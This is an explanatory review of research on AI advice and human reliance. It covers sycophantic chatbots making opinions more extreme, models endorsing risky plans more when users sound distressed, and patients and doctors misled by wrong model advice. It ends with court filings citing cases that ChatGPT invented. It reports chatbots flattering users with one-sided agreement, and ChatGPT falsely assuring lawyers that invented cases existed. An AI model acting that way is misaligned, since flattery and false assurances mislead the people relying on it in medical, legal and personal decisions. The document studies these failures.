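*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), still a preprint, reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. In the first, described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary version, another with a version that validated their views, and a third with one that challenged them. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

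Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people's views had the opposite effect. People who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable difference in self-ratings between sycophantic and neutral chatbots over three weeks.

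Participants regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, so asking users whether a chatbot is fair is a poor way to detect sycophancy. In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of validation from those of one-sided facts. The facts accounted for most of the change in opinions, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversations. A developer who removed only the validation might therefore make a chatbot less pleasant but not much less misleading.

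### Ordinary chatbots and opposite-leaning users

Most of these effects come from chatbots that researchers instructed to agree or disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured the effect of a more typical chatbot on 1,510 Americans. Each participant faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much money to give a stranger or whether to redistribute a prize. They said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after discussing the decision with the chatbot for up to four minutes. Many of the decisions affected real payments, usually of a few dollars.

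The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. If people had taken those arguments at face value, users who leaned in opposite directions should have moved further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this as:

change in divergence = gap between opposite-leaning people with AI − gap without AI

Without AI, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The chatbot reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth, with both sides moving towards the middle. Of 249 experts who forecast the result, 82% had expected the gap to grow. A version instructed to be more sycophantic gave 77% supporting arguments and left the gap about the same as without AI.

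People may discount a chatbot's agreement because they expect it, but still learn from the opposing arguments it raises. In decisions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy slightly. More sycophancy pushed people towards their original leaning, which helps to explain why other studies found harm, but at ordinary levels the useful information outweighed this effect. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the unmodified chatbots in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues also had no effect on opinions. In the donation experiment, a chatbot that approved of most people's plans made no measurable difference to what they gave.

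Convergence doesn't show that the advice was unbiased. A chatbot that gave everyone the same bad recommendation would also bring people with opposite leanings closer together, so a general preference for inaction could spread among users without increasing their disagreement. The decisions also involved unfamiliar games and small payments, while someone who has spent months building a case against a sibling may be less open to opposing arguments and has usually told the chatbot only one side of the story.

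### Emotional appeals

People often make important personal decisions while upset. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (August 2026), Shin, Han and colleagues tested whether distress makes models more likely to approve of a premature plan. In one scenario, an office worker with 500 followers, $75 a month from writing and six months of savings wants to write full-time. The others involved borrowing to expand an online shop and emigrating without a job or visa plan.

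A simulated user presented the facts in a single message, over several unemotional messages, or over the same number of messages expressing burnout, loneliness or desperation. The user then announced the decision and asked for reassurance. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how strongly they encouraged the decision. Across 324 conversations, the average score was 12.2 with a single message, 18.6 with several unemotional messages and 31.5 with several emotional ones.

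| Model | Without emotion | With emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 |

Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed the plan significantly more when the user was distressed, and a company's more expensive model did not reliably avoid the problem. Part of the increase may be kindness, since a reply can be gentler with a distressed person and still advise against quitting. Supportive tone is one of eight equally weighted items in the score. If that item alone rose from its minimum to its maximum, the score would rise by 12.5 points out of 100, almost the whole average increase of 12.9, though that item probably rose by less.

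Emotion can also be relevant to the decision. The would-be writer tells the chatbot "I really don't think I can hold on", which is a reason to consider leaving the job, even if it doesn't make writing a safer way to earn a living. Scoring the tone and the recommendation separately would make the result easier to interpret. The study had no human users, so it shows how models respond to distress but not whether those responses lead more people to quit their jobs.

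### What people want from an adviser

Agreement can be appropriate. Someone who has decided to leave a violent partner may need support, and an adviser who raises objections for the sake of balance could do harm. A chatbot is sycophantic only if it would have agreed regardless of the merits, which is hard to judge from a single conversation.

People also don't always choose the adviser who agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read AI advice on eight dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with their children. For each dilemma, one adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and based its reasons on those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons, and a third used the person's values to argue for the opposite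 option. For example, the third adviser might tell a parent who put family first to take the promotion because the extra income would help the children.

Participants chose the adviser that shared their values but opposed their favoured option in 40% of cases. That was about 8 percentage points more often than they chose the adviser that shared their values and recommended that option. Park and colleagues conclude that people seeking advice care especially about an adviser's reasons. But when two advisers both recommended the favoured option, participants chose the one that shared their values only about 2 points more often. Participants may just have liked an argument they hadn't thought of.

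The researchers also inferred from the questionnaire which option each participant favoured, so the "opposite" recommendation was probably sometimes what the person wanted to do. When participants imagined giving the AI a role in new tasks, their preference for this adviser weakened. The share who wanted no AI adviser rose from 12% when the AI would only be consulted to 38% when it would act on their behalf.

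People seem to want more agreement when the problem is their own. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best rather than that it gave the most useful advice. This preference may have a limit, since participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

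Whether newer models are less sycophantic depends on the measure. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance and 25% of those about relationships. The rate across all topics was 18% when users pushed back. The company then trained its models on invented relationship problems and tested them on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Another Claude model did the grading, and Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training.

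Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, sent the same opening messages to 102 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. Both results can be right, because Anthropic measured whether a model gives in or praises too much over a conversation, while Conlon and Schwardmann counted the arguments in its first reply. A model can learn to hold its position under pressure and still start with one-sided arguments.

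## Medical decisions by patients and doctors

Doctors can usually agree on the answer to a medical question, so researchers can count how often people make mistakes after consulting a language model. But most experiments use written cases that put no patient at risk, and only a few studies have followed clinicians while they treated real people.

### Describing symptoms to a chatbot

In 2026 Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford published an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios. Participants were asked which condition might explain the symptoms and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old models. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

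When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Much of this gap comes from poor communication. A patient may leave out an important symptom, or may see the right condition in a list and pick another. In both cases the patient gets little benefit from the model, but the model hasn't biased their judgement. If someone forgets to mention a stiff neck and hears that their headache is probably a migraine, the model has given a reasonable answer to an incomplete question.

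If induced bias were the main problem, people with a model should have done worse than the control group. They did no better, which is weaker evidence of bias because the models may have helped some people and misled others. For example, two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain in conversations with a model, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was told to get emergency care.

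People also did poorly on the two questions for different reasons. When identifying conditions, they scored about 60 percentage points below the models alone, so most of the useful information got lost in the conversation. They scored only about 12 points below the models when deciding what to do, because the models alone were wrong in nearly half of cases. Better communication would help much less with that decision, which determines whether a patient gets care in time.

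A patient's own bias can also make the model's answer less accurate. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical exam questions, with simulated patients instead of real ones. Turning a question into a conversation changed accuracy by at most 6 points, but accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patient gave a cognitively biased account. For example, someone convinced that their chest pain is indigestion might mention only the heavy meal, and the chatbot's agreement would strengthen the patient's mistake. The loss in ordinary simulated conversations was much smaller than in the Oxford study, probably because simulated patients report symptoms more completely than real people do.

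### Judging inaccurate medical answers

People may also receive bad medical information from a model and be unable to tell. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions. Four doctors rated whether each AI answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). The researchers classed 56% of the answers as highly accurate and 44%, which had mostly received "maybe" or worse, as low in accuracy.

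In the first of three experiments, 98 people read ten answers each and guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They were right about half the time, as expected from random guessing. In the second, 96 other people imagined they were the patient and rated answers without knowing the source. Except in the first row, the table gives their average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| | Doctor's answer | Accurate AI answer | Inaccurate AI answer |
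|---|---|---|---|
| Considered valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek further medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The differences in whether they would follow the advice or seek further care were not statistically significant. On average, they rated the accurate AI answers slightly higher than the inaccurate ones, so they may have noticed some difference in quality, but this would rarely have stopped them from accepting a bad answer.

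In the third experiment, 100 people read that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by an AI, regardless of who or what had written them. The label made little difference overall. Calling the author a doctor raised trust in the accurate AI answers but not in the inaccurate ones.

The accuracy labels are less reliable than they look. An answer that got three votes of "maybe" and one of "yes" counted as inaccurate, although no doctor had called it wrong. The doctors who sorted the answers also seem to have known that an AI had written them. When Shekar and colleagues tested the effect of knowing the source, doctors who knew it rated AI answers significantly lower than doctors' answers, while six doctors who didn't know it found no significant difference in accuracy. Lay readers who rated AI and doctors' answers about equally may therefore have been less mistaken than the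 paper's title suggests.

The doctors' answers were also an easy standard to match. They were short forum posts, often hurried and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's. In a real consultation, the doctor can ask follow-up questions. The participants had none of the symptoms and did not act on the advice, so their ratings measure only trust and intentions.

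In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About 48% of those 63 said they had followed the advice, and 19% said they had checked it against another source. Both shares were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. The groups are small, with only 12 chatbot users who checked, and following a chatbot's advice is not always a mistake, for example when it suggests drinking more water.

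### Doctors who received planted errors

Doctors know much more about medicine than patients do, so they should be better at spotting a wrong answer. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and their usual reference sources.

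The researchers randomly divided the doctors into two groups of 22. One group could see ChatGPT's unchanged recommendations. The other could see recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. The doctors could choose whether to read the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group read it.

The main measure rewards good reasoning as well as the right diagnosis. AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the plan that the researchers registered before the trial, sets out how doctors earn points on each case:

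- one point for each plausible diagnosis, up to three
- up to two points each for the findings that support a diagnosis and the findings that oppose it
- up to two points for the diagnosis they consider most likely
- up to two points for each of three next steps, such as a blood test

The score is the percentage of available points earned. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had seen. The most likely diagnosis earns only two points, so someone who gets it wrong can still score well by reasoning carefully about the alternatives.

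| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Right diagnosis in first place | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors had no effect on those cases, the whole loss came from the other three, and the reasoning score fell there by twice the average, or about 28 points. The same calculation with the unadjusted figures implies that doctors named the right diagnosis first in about 62% of flawed cases, compared with about 90% when the advice was sound. The true loss on flawed cases could differ, since a doctor who notices one error may distrust good advice too.

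### Why both groups had AI advice

Qazi and colleagues gave both groups access to an AI to isolate the effect of its errors. Comparing flawed advice with no advice would have mixed that effect with everything else that changes when doctors can consult a model, such as the time they spend reading its answers.

The 14-point gap, however, combines two effects. Flawed advice misled one group on three cases, and that group also missed the help that the other group got from sound advice on the same cases. Suppose that doctors with no AI would have scored 75% (an invented figure), compared with 85% after sound advice and 57% after flawed advice. Flawed advice would then lower scores by 28 points compared with sound advice, but by only 18 compared with no advice.

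With those figures, doctors would do better on average with the AI than without it as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 36% of cases:

(85 − 75) / 28 ≈ 0.36

In the trial, the model was wrong in half the cases the second group saw, so the results measure how vulnerable doctors are when a model errs. To learn how often patients are harmed, one would also need to know how often models err in practice, how often someone catches the mistake later, and what happens to the patient if nobody does.

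The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped. It shows only that doctors could still be misled after 20 hours of training. Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole effect to automation bias, but the scores can't show whether a doctor accepted an answer without checking it or checked it and still found the error convincing. A doctor who checked might need better reference material more than a reminder to be careful.

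### Whether experience protects

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a breast-screening study that compares beginners and experts more directly. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

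| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience reduced the harm, but much of it remained. The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was right and differed noticeably only when it was wrong. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases where the AI was right would therefore conclude that an inexperienced radiologist with AI is as good as an expert.

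As in the Pakistani trial, the comparison is between wrong and right advice, so part of each fall comes from losing the help of right advice. The radiologists also saw only a rating, whereas a language model gives a fluent argument for its answer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, this is likely to make people more deferential, though the review found no study that had tested it directly.

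*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline without advice. Wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline. Correct advice raised the "probability" of a right decision tenfold, according to the review, but this must refer to odds unless fewer than one in ten decisions were right to begin with. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong AI outputs more often.

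Experts are not always affected this much. The pathology experts in the study by Rosbach and colleagues seldom gave up a correct judgement after wrong advice. They had formed a judgement before they saw the AI's figure, whereas the radiologists saw the suggestion with the image. This may explain some of the difference, because a doctor who has already committed to an answer can compare the advice with it, but the tasks also differ in many other ways.

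### Warnings for doctors

Since training and experience don't fully protect doctors, Qazi's team next tried warning them when the advice might be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 72 doctors to see recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 with or without warnings. Doctors needed at least 10 hours of training in using a language model to take part, according to the trial listing on Decentrialz. Everyone judged six written cases, and this time both groups received planted errors in three.

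The warnings included ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which was meant to give doctors a realistic idea of how far to trust it in general. For each case, they also showed a numerical accuracy rating and a red, yellow or green light. The rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This improvement is about half the size of the difference caused by errors in the first trial, but the two trials used different doctors and different models, so the comparison only roughly indicates how much of the harm the warnings prevented. At the lower end of the interval, the benefit would be too small to matter much.

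A warning can also do harm if it makes doctors reject good advice. The 7.6 points are an average over sound and flawed cases, which could hide such a cost. For example, a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 5 on the sound ones would produce an average gain of 7.5. A hospital would need the two figures separately, because sound advice should be far more common in practice than it was in the trial. If one case in ten were flawed, the same warnings would lower the average score by 2.5 points:

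0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5

The trial also can't show which part of the warning worked, since doctors saw both parts or neither. The coloured light seems more useful because it marks which cases to check. But errors were probably easier to detect in the trial than they would be in a clinic, because the researchers wrote them into ChatGPT's recommendations and other models were unlikely to make the same ones. Models often learn from similar text, so they may make the same mistake on their own, and the light would then stay green even though the recommendation was wrong.

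Another option is to change the form of the advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* is based on the idea that an explanation can help doctors verify a suggested diagnosis. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises the experiment, in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Step-by-step explanations improved their accuracy most. Explanations that listed possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

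One possible reason is that a radiologist can compare each step of an argument with the scan, while a list of alternatives looks thorough but offers less to check. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

### GPT-4 and American doctors

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether doctors gain anything from using an unaltered model. Trials with planted errors cannot show this, because they only measure what doctors lose when a model is wrong. In this American trial, run in late 2023, 50 doctors had an hour to work on up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 along with conventional resources such as Google and a medical reference site, and the rest had only the conventional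 resources. Qazi's team later used much the same scoring scheme as this trial.

Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval, −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, but it attempted each case only three times, and the confidence interval for its advantage over doctors without AI was wide, from 2 to 30 points.

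As in the Oxford study, the model did much better alone than people did with its help. The American doctors' main problem was being unable or unwilling to use the model's knowledge, rather than being misled by it. Part of the reason may be that Goh and colleagues had developed a careful prompt for the model, while the doctors wrote their own. A quarter of the doctors had used a language model at most once. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because both the models and doctors' experience with them have changed a great deal. But it illustrates that doctors can rely too little on an AI as well as too much, and that removing every error from its advice would not guarantee better decisions.

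### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a language model with real patients since February 2024. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of training and a one-year internship. The tool, AI Consult, sends the notes of a visit, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o and returns comments on the diagnosis and treatment.

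AI Consult's records show how often a model makes potentially harmful suggestions in ordinary use, because nobody planted errors in its advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had clicked a button to ask for AI Consult's comments. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%) and considered 37 of these a major concern and 78 a minor one.

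Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 visits and partly in 42, or 58% altogether. They acted on only 22% of the advice that could have made a risky plan safer. But there was so much more of this safer advice that it reduced a risk in 118 visits, while harmful advice reached the final notes in 67. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

The gap between 58% and 22% may reflect clinicians' reluctance to revise their plans more than the persuasive power of bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, most turned out to be omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians "followed" such advice by leaving the plan alone, but had to change the plan to follow helpful advice. Although the mistake in these cases started with the clinician, an AI that approves a wrong plan can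 still do harm by making a second look less likely, as a sycophantic chatbot might.

The error rate also puts the planted errors in proportion. If flawed advice cost 28 points on a case, as it may have done in Pakistan, and 7.8% of cases had flawed advice, the average loss over all cases would be:

0.078 × 28 points ≈ 2.2 points

This is only an illustration. The researchers in Pakistan planted clinically significant errors, while many of the errors in Kenya were minor or a matter of judgement, and one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns. Still, the illustration shows how a severe effect on the cases that go wrong can coexist with a small average effect, or with a net benefit once the sound advice is counted.

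### Fewer errors in patients' records

In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult that checks each visit in the background. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell means a moderate one, which the clinician may ignore. The clinician must read and acknowledge a red warning before continuing. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. After a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, the clinical officer listened to his heart and heard signs of a defect, which a specialist later confirmed. The officer said she would have missed it "on any other day".

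*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors reviewed some of the records for mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 48% and 55%.

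Clinicians also seemed to learn to avoid the problems the tool flagged. The share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study. If clinicians had stopped thinking for themselves, one would expect that share to have risen.

Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes the model, and others for Penda, which built the tool. The study also measured quality of care indirectly, by having reviewers judge what clinicians had written. A tool that prompts people to complete their notes can make the same treatment look better on paper. GPT-4.1's reviews showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' reviews, so a model's ratings may be too generous when another model has helped with the work. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group,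 a difference that could be due to chance.

### A randomised trial with real patients

A more rigorous test followed between April and July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Doctors who didn't know which patients' clinicians had used AI decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

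Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the AI group had an estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients than the control group. The direction probably changed because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly over the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with AI and 24 saw one without. The plausible range for the adjusted estimate ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. The trial therefore found no clear benefit, but its results make a large harm to the average patient unlikely.

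The quality of the records did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI for both diagnosis and treatment plan. Several things could explain why better decisions on paper did not make patients measurably healthier. Most people with a cough or a mild infection recover whatever the clinician does, and two weeks may be too short to see the effect of better treatment for conditions such as high blood pressure. The trial was also designed to be large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians were free to ignore.

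Clinicians often ignored the advice, at least in part. A panel examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and only 42 pieces unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel judged their response unjustified in 716. At most 42 of those unjustified responses were to bad advice, so at least 674 were to advice that was sound or neutral. Underreliance was therefore a much more common problem than overreliance for these clinicians.

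This differs sharply from the trials with written cases. One possible reason is the clinicians' greater responsibility for real patients, but they were also busy, had their own habits and sometimes received advice that didn't suit a Kenyan clinic. The earlier safety review found suggestions for tests and drugs that the clinics didn't have. None of the studies compared grave cases with mild ones, so they don't show whether clinicians defer less to an AI when the stakes are higher.

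*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors deferred too much to a chatbot in another trial with real patients, where the chatbot prepared an assessment before the patient saw a specialist. If doctors had copied these assessments, their notes should have differed systematically from those of doctors who hadn't received one. A classifier trained to tell the two kinds of notes apart did little better than chance, and separate comparisons of diagnoses, tests and treatment plans found no significant differences. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but these analyses wouldn't detect a few doctors who each accepted a single wrong suggestion.

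Rare mistakes are also the main uncertainty in the Kenyan trial. Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or went into hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these outcomes to the tool. But the researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. If bad advice led to one additional death in every 10,000 visits, a trial of this size would most likely include none or one, too few to distinguish from chance.

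## Court filings with invented citations

A lawyer who cites an invented case puts the mistake in a public record, where the other side has good reason to look for it, whereas a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion may never find out. Since 2023, judges in dozens of countries have written decisions about filings that relied on cases or quotations invented by a language model. The people who filed them had clients, money or careers at risk, and searching a legal database would often have exposed the invention within minutes.

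### Mata v. Avianca

In the best-known case, a passenger sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, and his lawyers, whose research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, used ChatGPT to research their reply. The reply cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of court decisions about such filings.

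Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the court asked for copies. According to the encyclopedia article *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, the passenger's lawyers received assurances from ChatGPT that the cases "indeed exist" and were in the main legal databases. These lawyers then submitted texts to the court that ChatGPT had also generated.

In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that lawyers may use a reliable AI tool but must make sure their filings are accurate. Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT* notes that he would not have punished them if they had admitted the mistake immediately.

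### A brief with five signatures

About two years later, lawyers were still making the same mistake. Lexos Media IP had sued the retailer Overstock over patents on changing a cursor's image on a website. Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert and to decide the case without a trial. On 7 July 2025, Lexos's lawyers filed a brief opposing each request, as Thyagarajan reported for the legal news site Bar and Bench.

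Sandeep Seth, one of the lawyers, was mainly responsible for the brief defending the expert. According to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*, he said in a sworn statement that he had asked ChatGPT to help him find federal case law. The filings contained nonexistent cases, invented quotations and misstatements of the law. Supreme Today's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11 Sanctions for Generative AI Misuse* traces these errors to his use of ChatGPT without verifying its output.

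Five lawyers signed the brief, but nobody made sure that every cited decision existed and supported the argument. They may not have proofread it closely either. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas's *Memorandum and Order* reproduces the brief's title, which gives the first name of Lexos's own expert as "Samule".

Overstock pointed out the errors on 15 July, and eight days later Lexos asked permission to correct them. Judge Julie Robinson let the lawyers remove the invented material but not improve their arguments, because that would have been unfair to Overstock. In December she ordered the lawyers to explain why she should not sanction them, and all five submitted declarations with Lexos Media IP's *Response to Show Cause Order, Doc. 213* (2026).

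On 2 February 2026 the judge held that all five lawyers had violated Rule 11, which requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before they sign a filing. The penalties included fines of $1,000 to $5,000, according to Reuters' *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026).

The other four lawyers seem to have trusted a colleague rather than a language model. Each should have checked the brief independently before signing it, but a lawyer who sees four other names on a brief may assume that someone else has read the cases. Supervisors and co-authors made that mistake long before language models existed, so overreliance on AI doesn't fully explain the case.

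### Two withdrawn rulings

Judges have made similar mistakes. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings after litigants found errors in them. Grassley (2025), then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors in a securities ruling by Julien Neals of New Jersey. The ruling quoted statements that the defendants denied making, included other quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and misstated the outcomes of some cases.

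In letters that October, Neals and Henry Wingate of Mississippi explained what had happened. A law school intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025). Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesise information, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled opinions*.

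Both judges said the rulings had skipped their offices' usual review and that they had since tightened it, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors in US court rulings* (2025). The rulings mattered greatly to the parties, but the judges had less at stake personally, because a federal judge does not normally pay a fine or lose a client over a flawed ruling.

### The Charlotin database

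Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations in court were a problem. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, but he includes some decisions in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed.

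Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in the database's downloadable file on 12 October 2026.

| Who relied on the material | US entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as expert witnesses | about 20 | 1% |

Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by the date of the count. Worldwide, however, the number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

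In earlier tests, the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive versions of the free ChatGPT. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the reference belonged to a different case. The rate fell from about 25% with early versions to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

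If each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being fake, a brief with 15 citations would contain at least one fake 64% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹⁵ ≈ 0.64

At 1.23%, the figure would be 17%. Fake citations probably cluster in certain briefs, which would lower both figures, but newer versions cite more cases per document.

These results don't rule out Charlotin's explanation, because the tests stopped at GPT-5.1 and models have improved since. But decisions lag behind filings (by nearly seven months in the Lexos case), so many of the 2026 decisions probably concern text that 2025 models wrote.

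### Biases that could explain the missing checks

Automation bias is the easiest bias to look for in court records, because a skipped check can be visible in the filing. If a signed brief cites a nonexistent case, either nobody looked the case up or someone did and filed the brief anyway. The lawyers in Mata come closest to a clear example of the bias, since they asked ChatGPT itself whether its cases were real.

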